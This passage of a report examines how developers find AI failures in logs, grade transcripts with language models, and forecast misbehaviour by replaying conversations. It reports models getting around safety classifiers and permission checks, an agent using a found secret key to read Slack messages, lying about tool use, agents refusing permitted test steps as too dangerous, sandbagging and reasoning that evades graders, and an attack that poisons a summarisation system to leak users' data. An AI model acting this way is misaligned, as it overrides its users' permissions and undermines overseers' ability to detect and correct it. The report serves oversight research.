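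This approach can make a scoring error look like a weakness in the models. Saban lists 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures, and 809 of these come from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Leading models normally get most of both right, so a scoring fault seems more likely than a shared weakness. Saban himself suspects that one group in a separate experiment with longer conversations reflects a fault in the software that tested GPT-5.4. Reading a few examples from each group would help catch such mistakes.

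*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method for grouping failures in recordings of robots and car crashes. A model that can interpret images explained what went wrong in each recording. A language model then sorted the explanations into categories several times, with differently worded instructions, and merged the results. For kitchen robot failures, the merged categories covered all eight types that experts had defined. BERTopic, a standard method that clusters embeddings, scored 0.625 out of 1 for coverage.

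The individual explanations were less reliable than the categories. Another model judged that 76% of the explanations for simulated robots matched the experts' explanations, but only 57% of those for real robots did. Every recording also contained a known failure, such as a dropped pot or a collision. Failures in chat logs aren't marked in advance, so a reviewer must find them before grouping them.

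### Whether the named patterns hold up

When a language model names a group, it proposes an explanation of what the cases share, and a convincing title can still be wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether such methods could recover failure patterns that the researchers already knew about. They used 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by the skill each one required, and parts of MMLU labelled by subject. They calculated two figures for each skill or subject:

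coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / correct answers in the group

They counted a group as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the items wrong. Each method then had to describe the patterns without access to the labels. A model scored how well the closest description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The table shows each method's lowest and highest average scores across the models and subjects tested, when the method was not also given the tested model's written reasoning.

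| Method | What it does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Shows a language model all the wrong answers and asks what they share | 2.86 | 4.47 |
| D5 | Asks a language model how the wrong answers differ from the correct ones | 2.40 | 3.43 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters embeddings, then describes and refines each group | 2.40 | 3.13 |
| Mapper graphs | Divides the embeddings into overlapping groups and merges those with many errors | 1.67 | 4.53 |

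Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions scoring 4 usually had enough detail to be useful, while those scoring 3 often left out something important. IntegrAI never reached 4, even with the model's reasoning added, when its best score was 3.25. D5, which compared wrong answers with correct ones, did worse than direct prompting in six of the seven settings.

Direct prompting works only when all the mistakes fit into one prompt, so it can't simply replace clustering for a million conversations. The scores also count only the known patterns that a method recovers, so they don't penalize it for producing false patterns as well.

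The labels also showed that many errors followed no known pattern. For GPT-4o, one mathematical skill had an error ratio high enough to count as a pattern, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's mistakes. For the older GPT-3.5, five skills did, and together they accounted for 37.6%. Other ways of dividing the problems might reveal more patterns. But if stronger models tend to make more scattered mistakes, clustering will become less useful as models improve.

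The best evidence that such patterns hold on new data comes from the work on cars and robots. Gupta and colleagues gave a monitoring model a list of the failure types they had found in one collection of dashcam videos, then tested it on 200 videos from another. Its F1 score was 77.9 with the list and 69.6 without it. For an indoor robot in an unfamiliar building, the list raised the score from 40.5 to 50.0.

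The researchers also used the list to decide what extra training data to collect for the robot. Data from places that resembled its known failures cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data collected evenly cut it only to 34%.

For language models, Saban left out one model at a time and predicted which groups of tasks it would fail. Predicting from the most similar remaining model's results gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. Tasks that every model fails because of bad scoring are easy to predict, which may have inflated both figures. Saban also tested only models of roughly the same ability as those he used to build the groups, so a developer releasing a stronger model can't assume the old groups will predict its failures.

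### How rare cases disappear

Suppose Clio sorts a million conversations into 1,000 groups, and ten of the conversations contain a serious failure (a prevalence of 1 in 100,000). Clio can miss the failure at almost every step.

A recurring failure may be lost when the first model describes the conversations. If ten users ask for help with code and the assistant lies to each of them about testing it, accurate descriptions of their requests will leave out the lies. Later steps use only the descriptions, so they can't recover the missing information.

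Even if the descriptions mention the failure, k-means is unlikely to give ten conversations their own group, because it works by reducing the total squared distance between conversations and their nearest centres. Suppose each of the ten lies at a squared distance of 1 from its nearest centre. Moving a centre onto them would reduce the total by at most 10. Using that centre to split an ordinary group of 1,000 would reduce the total by 20 if it lowered each conversation's squared distance by just 0.02.

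The ten cases may therefore end up among about 990 harmless conversations. If the model that writes the title reads 50 descriptions chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten are included. Even if one is, the model's task is to describe what the group has in common.

Averaging the ratings also hides the cases. If the ten conversations are rated 5 for concern, the maximum, and the other 990 are rated 1, the group's average is 1.04. When Tamkin and colleagues charted concern ratings against classifier flags, they left out groups averaging below 1.75 to keep the chart readable. If every conversation in a group were rated either 1 or 5, nearly 19% would have to be rated 5 for the group to reach that average.

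HDBSCAN avoids forcing unusual cases into a group, but it labels isolated ones as noise. Saban set the minimum group size at ten tasks. The algorithm labelled between 3.0% and 45.2% of the same tasks as noise, depending on how much weight he gave to their wording. In his experiment with longer conversations, the figure was about 26%. An analyst's choice of settings can therefore determine whether a rare failure appears in a group.

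Gupta and colleagues suggest treating cases that fit no category as possible rare or new failures. This is sensible for a few hundred recordings, but if 26% of a million conversations fit no category, someone would have to examine 260,000 of them.

Even if the ten cases formed their own group, Clio's privacy protections could remove it, because in ordinary use Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Annamalai and colleagues give fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few.

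For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off these minimum sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can see the results and trace them to individual accounts. Removing these limits stops Clio from deleting small groups, but it doesn't help if the cases never formed a group. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

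Filtering the conversations first, as Anthropic did for the elections, makes rare cases easier to find. If a filter selected 1,000 conversations that included all ten failures, the failures would make up 1% of the material instead of 0.001%, and people could read all of it. But a filter can miss the unexpected failures that clustering was supposed to reveal.

### What the summaries can give away

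Clio discards small groups because a summary of a few conversations could identify the people in them. Tamkin and colleagues tested its protections with an automated checker on 5,000 conversations. The checker found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, in 1.5% of the descriptions, and in none of the group summaries. In a separate test of 1,237 examples, the checker was right 98% of the time. These results are reassuring about accidental leaks, but the test of Clio's protections did not cover deliberate attempts to cause leaks.

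Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's protections against an attacker who adds conversations designed to expose another user's information. They used their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and added invented medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the person's disease from the summaries.

When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the disease for 39% of the targets. An informed guess from the same facts, without the summaries, was right for 22%. In another version, the attacker answered only when a summary appeared to reveal the disease. It answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time.

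The attack worked less often on larger collections. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack extracted the disease of 26% of targets with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic has run Clio on a million conversations or more, where the share might be lower still. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2% is serious because the attacker can be certain of the answer. They left out Clio's final privacy check in these experiments, but they found that such checks miss major leaks.

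Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. Outside auditors who tested the system for the August 2026 pilot reported that they could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attack in which an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, adds conversations and then reads the published summaries. The audit is therefore weak evidence that this attack would fail. However, the attack would be harder on the live system, where someone might have to add a very large number of conversations.

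Differential privacy would give stronger protection, because it sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Tamkin and colleagues did not use it because it is difficult to apply to detailed written summaries. It would also make rare failures harder to find, because a summary that barely depends on any one user's data can't reliably reveal a failure that happened only to that user. To look for such cases, a reviewer needs access to the conversations themselves.

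## Using language models to grade transcripts

Even a reviewer with access to the conversations needs a language model to read and grade most of them. People have to write the grading criteria and then check how often the model's labels are wrong.

### Building and checking a grader

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed instructions for grading transcripts with language models and follows one example from start to finish. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and several other institutions. They had tested AI agents on 40 hacking puzzles, ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found that agents had declined to take certain steps, calling them "too dangerous".

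The team first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so the team wrote criteria for a language model grader. The grader assigned each transcript one of four labels: an earnest attempt, some refusal but real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, or persistent refusal. The team tested it on ten transcripts, then on ten more, and corrected its instructions along the way. In some cases, the grader had started solving the puzzle instead of grading the attempt.

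Dubois and colleagues recommend defining every label, giving examples that do and don't fit it, and asking the grader to explain its reasons before it chooses a label. The grader may also need facts that the transcript lacks, such as the intended solution when it is checking for cheating.

People then label a sample of transcripts to measure the grader's recall and false-positive rate. The sample should include borderline cases, as well as transcripts that the grader did not flag, since any it missed will be among them. When the label is a matter of judgement, several people should label each transcript. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a researcher from the AI research organisation Transluce points out that people struggle to agree even on what counts as sycophancy.

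The labellers shouldn't see the grader's answer before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether models recommend items that exist in a shop's or film site's catalogue, used a labelling form that showed the grader's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with the grader, which makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

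The refusal grader labelled 99.0% of 400 transcripts correctly, and its F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. These results are excellent, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the correct labels. Dubois and co-authors also name two different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, as the grader in this test. They later widened the definition of avoidance to include agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, then checked the revised grader against the same labelled transcripts, though a fresh sample would have been a fairer test. They advise repeating the whole validation whenever the grading model changes, and say that nobody has settled how large the labelled sample should be.

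In large reviews, a second grader usually checks what the first one flags. Suppose the first grader flags 1,500 of a million transcripts, and 500 of these are real failures. If the second grader keeps 95% of the real failures and rejects 80% of the false alarms, people have 475 real failures and 200 false alarms left to read. The gain is smaller if both graders are the same model with the same criteria, since the second tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

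### Reading long agent transcripts

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one task, and a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text, so Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting transcripts into pieces. They graded whole transcripts when checking for refusals, however, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

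Splitting a transcript can hide harm that depends on several steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a user who asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model looked through a running service's settings, found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages as if it were that service. Reading settings and checking messages are both normal parts of debugging, but the user had not clearly given permission to use the key. A grader can detect this only by comparing the action with the user's request, which may be hundreds of messages earlier.

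False alarms also add up across the pieces. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces and a transcript has 200 of them, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless transcript is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Estimating a grader's error rate on whole transcripts from its error rate on single steps assumes that the errors are independent. The single-step rate is therefore a poor guide to the whole-transcript rate, and the labelled sample needs to use the same units that the grader will count.

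Graders sometimes flag content that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues reduce this by requiring the grader to cite the relevant passage with line numbers, so a person can check a flag in seconds instead of rereading the whole transcript. Citations don't help with missed cases, because a grader that finds nothing has no passage to cite.

Transluce built a tool called Docent for this kind of checking. According to Transluce, a user starts with a vague idea such as "cheating", and Docent helps turn it into a detailed decision procedure for a grader. The tool also lets people record their own judgements of particular runs. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that the grader applies the procedure to one transcript at a time, and that a separate step can cluster the results. Transluce's *Search and clustering* says that citations appear as links into the transcript.

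Government evaluators mostly read transcripts to find out whether their own tests worked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of which would fill dozens of pages. The researchers found refusals, faulty tool use and failures specific to certain models. A pass rate would count all of these as failed attempts, so a model that refused could look like one that lacked the skill. CAISI has used graders to look for the opposite problem, agents that pass tests by cheating. The UK institute has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript.

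### What developers' graders have flagged

Developers have the most transcripts to review, including those from their own staff. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. These cases were fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses), and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a separate goal. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around classifiers or broke permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

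As with messages and users, the rate depends on the unit being counted. If an agent needed 100 completions for a typical task and each case fell in a different task, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that 1% of tasks contained a case.

According to Astra's system card, OpenAI had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each regenerate the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. A grader then assigned each result a category and a severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

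| Severity assigned by the grader | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4, part of a broader misaligned plan | 0 | 0 |

Astra did, however, receive more flags for searching for credentials. OpenAI describes four of the severity-3 cases, including the one with the secret key, but the comparison counts flags, not cases that people confirmed. OpenAI says the grader has assigned severity 4, the top of the scale, only in false positives and staged tests of the grader.

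### Correcting a rate for grader errors

When a failure is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, so the share of flagged transcripts needs correcting. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The flagged transcripts are the bad ones that the grader catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

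observed rate = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

true prevalence = (observed rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a grader flags 0.15% of transcripts, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The estimate is (0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.056%. Two-thirds of the flags are then false alarms. The result depends heavily on a false-positive rate that is hard to measure:

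| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 0.10% | 0.056% |
| 0.15% | 0% |
| 0.20% | −0.056% |

An error in recall matters much less. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.056% to 0.063%. A team that wants to use the correction for a rare failure should therefore label mostly harmless transcripts, and it would need a great many. Even with ten false positives among 10,000 harmless transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which covers most of the rates in the table.

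Corrected rates can fall below zero in practice, as three of the four did for one film catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*. The labelled sample for that catalogue contained only three recommendations from outside the catalogue. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when recall and the false-positive rate are close together, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

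The final estimate should reflect the uncertainty in both error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that does this and a way to choose the labelled sample that shortens the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, estimates the uncertainty by simulation. Its grader correctly matched 61 of 70 pairs of similar comments and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers drew new error rates from these results 10,000 times and recalculated the estimate each time. A sample that small is reasonable for something common but would be nearly useless for a rare failure, because a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make no errors on 94 negative examples about 91% of the time.

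The same researchers applied their error rates to 65,704 pairs, including some from two human reviewers, a kind of pair missing from the labelled sample. They call the assumption that the rates also hold for those pairs plausible but untested. Developers make a similar assumption when they measure a grader's error rates on one model's transcripts and apply them to the next model's.

For a rare failure, people can avoid much of the difficulty by reading a sample of the flagged transcripts instead of estimating how many are false. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million transcripts were flagged, an observed rate of 0.15%. If people read 300 of those at random and confirmed 100, they could estimate that 500 of the 1,500 were real. Dividing by the 90% recall gives 556 cases, or 0.056% of the million. If the recall figure is right, the 95% interval is roughly 0.047% to 0.064%, which is far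 narrower than the range in the table.

Without confirmed cases, even a clear difference between two models is uncertain. If OpenAI's grader wrongly gave a severity of 3 to 0.05% of harmless tasks, about 27 of the flags for each model would be false. Astra would then have about 7 real cases and GPT-5.6 Sol about 46, a larger proportional improvement than the published counts suggest. If the grader instead caught a smaller share of Astra's real cases than of Sol's, the improvement would be smaller than the counts suggest.

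Low recall is harder to correct for, because missed transcripts never reach a human reader. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for agents that handle customers' transactions, and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. On one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. If a grader with 20% recall and no false positives flags 10% of conversations, half of all the conversations contain a failure. The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, since it measured recall on patterns and not on single turns. Whatever the exact figure, it concludes that a developer can learn almost nothing from a flag rate near zero unless somebody has measured the grader's recall.

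### Blind spots that graders may share

Developers often have one of their own models grade another. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol to test how easily a grader could detect Astra's misbehaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. The post criticises Anthropic's methods but does not claim that Claude Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

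Comparing several graders is common, but shared blind spots would undermine it. If two graders each miss 20% of the bad transcripts and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same transcripts, 20% get past both, and the graders' agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

The evidence that this happens is limited. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which graders favoured their own output or that of similar models, but the size of the effect varied between datasets, so they advise measuring it each time. In the recommender study, the grader was slightly stricter with output from its own developer, although a single item out of 14 would account for the difference. A grader that prefers familiar writing can also still detect a lie. A more informative test would be to have people read transcripts that graders from several developers had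 all cleared, and count the failures.

### Behaviours that the criteria leave out

CAISI gives its graders a list of known ways to cheat on each test. This works well for tricks that someone has already noticed. But even people who have read the transcripts can write criteria that are too narrow. For example, Dubois and colleagues' definition of avoidance left out agents that claimed a puzzle was unsolvable. They found the gap by reviewing the results by hand.

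OpenAI has also had to extend its list, from 6 tracked categories of misaligned behaviour to 11. It says its tests of unwanted communication between agents don't cover agents that contact others working for the same user, although its staff had noticed this behaviour in internal testing.

Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" label, with an explanation, for cases that don't fit the criteria. Reviewers can also start with a broad question, such as whether anything went wrong, and write narrower criteria later. Both approaches are better for discovering failures than for counting them. Two people can't easily agree on whether an "other" label is correct, so its recall and false-positive rate are hard to measure.

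### Dependence on written reasoning

Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning because its actions don't always reveal what it was trying to do. A poor test result looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose (called sandbagging). A grader that reads the reasoning may be able to tell which happened, if the model wrote down the relevant reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a grader is less able to detect misbehaviour from the material it sees. Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade graders that rely on written reasoning under adversarial conditions, meaning tests in which OpenAI pushed the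 model to avoid detection.

The decline also appeared in tests where OpenAI did not encourage evasion. Graders that saw only Astra's reasoning generally did worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence they needed. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer. Graders that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's monitoring system does, also did worse on average, while those that saw only actions did better. These averages are only a rough guide, because OpenAI staff read some of the transcripts behind them and traced several differences to errors in the tests or the graders.

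In the adversarial tests, access to the model's actions made sabotage much easier to detect, and a grader designed to catch as much as possible missed almost none of it. Sandbagging was much harder to detect, and OpenAI writes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Anthropic's July report says that monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Opus 5. That was a different model with different graders, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that Anthropic missed anything. But the grader's recall for sandbagging is likely to be low, in which case finding none is only weak evidence that there was none.

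The decline also makes OpenAI's own comparison of the two models less reliable, because its grader judged the 54,218 coding tasks from the written reasoning. If the grader had lower recall for Astra, some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 reflects missed cases. Ignoring false positives, missed cases could explain the whole fall only if recall for Astra was less than half of recall for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be a large drop, and Astra also did better in most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some real improvement is likely, but the 53% reduction that OpenAI reports is much less certain.

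OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside ordinary text. A task that requires written reasoning should therefore still leave evidence in the transcript, but fewer tasks now require it. In results published in OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning at a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon is the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether the model evades graders.

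OpenAI is investigating graders that use a model's activations and so don't depend on what the model writes. The company says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

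## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A developer who grades real conversations learns about a failure only after users have run into it. Developers can look for failures earlier with deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to messages from past conversations. Williams and colleagues tested the method on four of OpenAI's releases, and OpenAI now uses it before releasing new models.

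### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
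4. Researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each entry, and count. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Each simulation covers a single response. In early trials, letting a conversation run on for several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

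The study's 1.3 million conversations came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. The researchers tracked 20 categories, eleven of which were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech or reinforcing a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

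For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before they first looked at the real rates.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI already had another way to compare models before release, using challenging prompts, which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. For those nine, the researchers checked which method better predicted whether a failure would become more or less common with each new model.

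In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremism. No model had responded unsafely to the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, little better than guessing.

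Predicting the actual rate is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
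| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had more than tripled and the simulation still came within 5% of the new rate. For fabricated facts, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. But some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any method that accounts for this will have a high correlation. The published figures give a correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, with a median error of a factor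 of about 1.5 for both.

The registered tests used a score that measures how surprising the real counts are, given a forecast:

score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

*N* is the number of real responses, *K* is how many the grader flagged, and *p* is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. The researchers averaged the difference in score over the categories and calculated a p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

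| Version of the forecasts | Against assuming no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, with the improved simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and had miscalculated the forecasts from challenging prompts. They corrected these mistakes after seeing the real rates, so they say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation, even though it is below 0.05.

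The simulation therefore did not beat the assumption that rates stay the same. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but the average depends heavily on a few common ones. Its gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, though the simulation would have been slightly behind even without it.

The simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first result is less impressive than it seems, because assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories that researchers select for having changed. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change that much. A developer could reasonably investigate large forecast changes and ignore small ones.

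The simulation's overall advantage over challenging prompts came almost entirely from three categories, which were sexual content, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing. The researchers converted results on the challenging prompts into rates by fitting a line for each category through data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 had given no unsafe responses to the challenging prompts on extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted lines produced forecasts far below the real rates in those two categories.

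The forecasts and the "real" rates are both based on failures counted by the same graders, so the two could agree closely even if the graders missed most failures.

### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that the automated audit can find something new is that it found GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Nobody had been tracking this behaviour. The audit found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so an audit before the release would have caught it. OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases.

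One retrospective success is weak evidence of how often the audit would miss something. OpenAI notes that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, which made it an easy case. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of failure above the study's detection threshold, about 0.003% of responses.

The study's worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In 700,000 responses, the predicted rate would mean 12 cases and the real rate nearly 250. The forecast implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

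In July 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it had seen no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The method had once missed about 95% of cases of this behaviour. OpenAI had since changed the simulation considerably, so that error may no longer apply, but a zero isn't reassuring until the method has been shown to reproduce a known rate.

### Where the errors came from

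A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for example if a search tool behaves differently, or because people talk to the new model about different things than they did with the old one. The researchers separated these two errors by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on users' real conversations with it.

Call the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations *F*, the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations *S*, and the real rate *R*. Then:

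*F* / *R* = (*F* / *S*) × (*S* / *R*)

*F*/*S* is the error from the mix of conversations, since the model and the simulated environment are the same in both. *S*/*R* is the error from the environment. Suppose the real rate *R* is 40, the simulated rate *S* on the new conversations is 20, and the forecast *F* from the old ones is 30. The environment halves the measured rate, the older conversations raise it by half, and the forecast is 25% too low. A forecast can therefore be fairly good even when it contains two larger errors that partly cancel.

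The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation before a release, but they can't obtain conversations that haven't happened yet.

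The results still depend on the mix of conversations. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its models' instructions during those weeks, so users' habits may not explain all the variation. The researchers drew conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent ones might have worked better. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 with recent GPT-5.4 conversations, it warned that the results reflected a particular point in time.

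Improving the simulation can make earlier forecasts harder to check, because the fifth step requires the same measurement before and after release. By the time OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its methods so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. It compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's real conversations and found a median error of 1.5. That comparison measures only the environment error, and no comparable check exists for the forecasts OpenAI published before the release.

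The same card lists changes that OpenAI expected from GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, including about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI counted a change as significant if the p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. At that threshold, about one category in ten would appear to change by chance.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI writes that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones. To check this, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in simulation and in a range of traditional tests.

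| What they measured | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classed the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning discussed how it would be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests included exam-style mathematics and coding tasks as well as tests for deception. The copy of GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise them mostly by obvious features of their format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

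The simulated rates in the last two rows are lower than the real ones. A reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper suggests this is because models tend to raise the possibility that they are being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and the simulation without simulated tools had fewer such surprises. If so, the lower rates are partly another sign that the simulated environment was incomplete.

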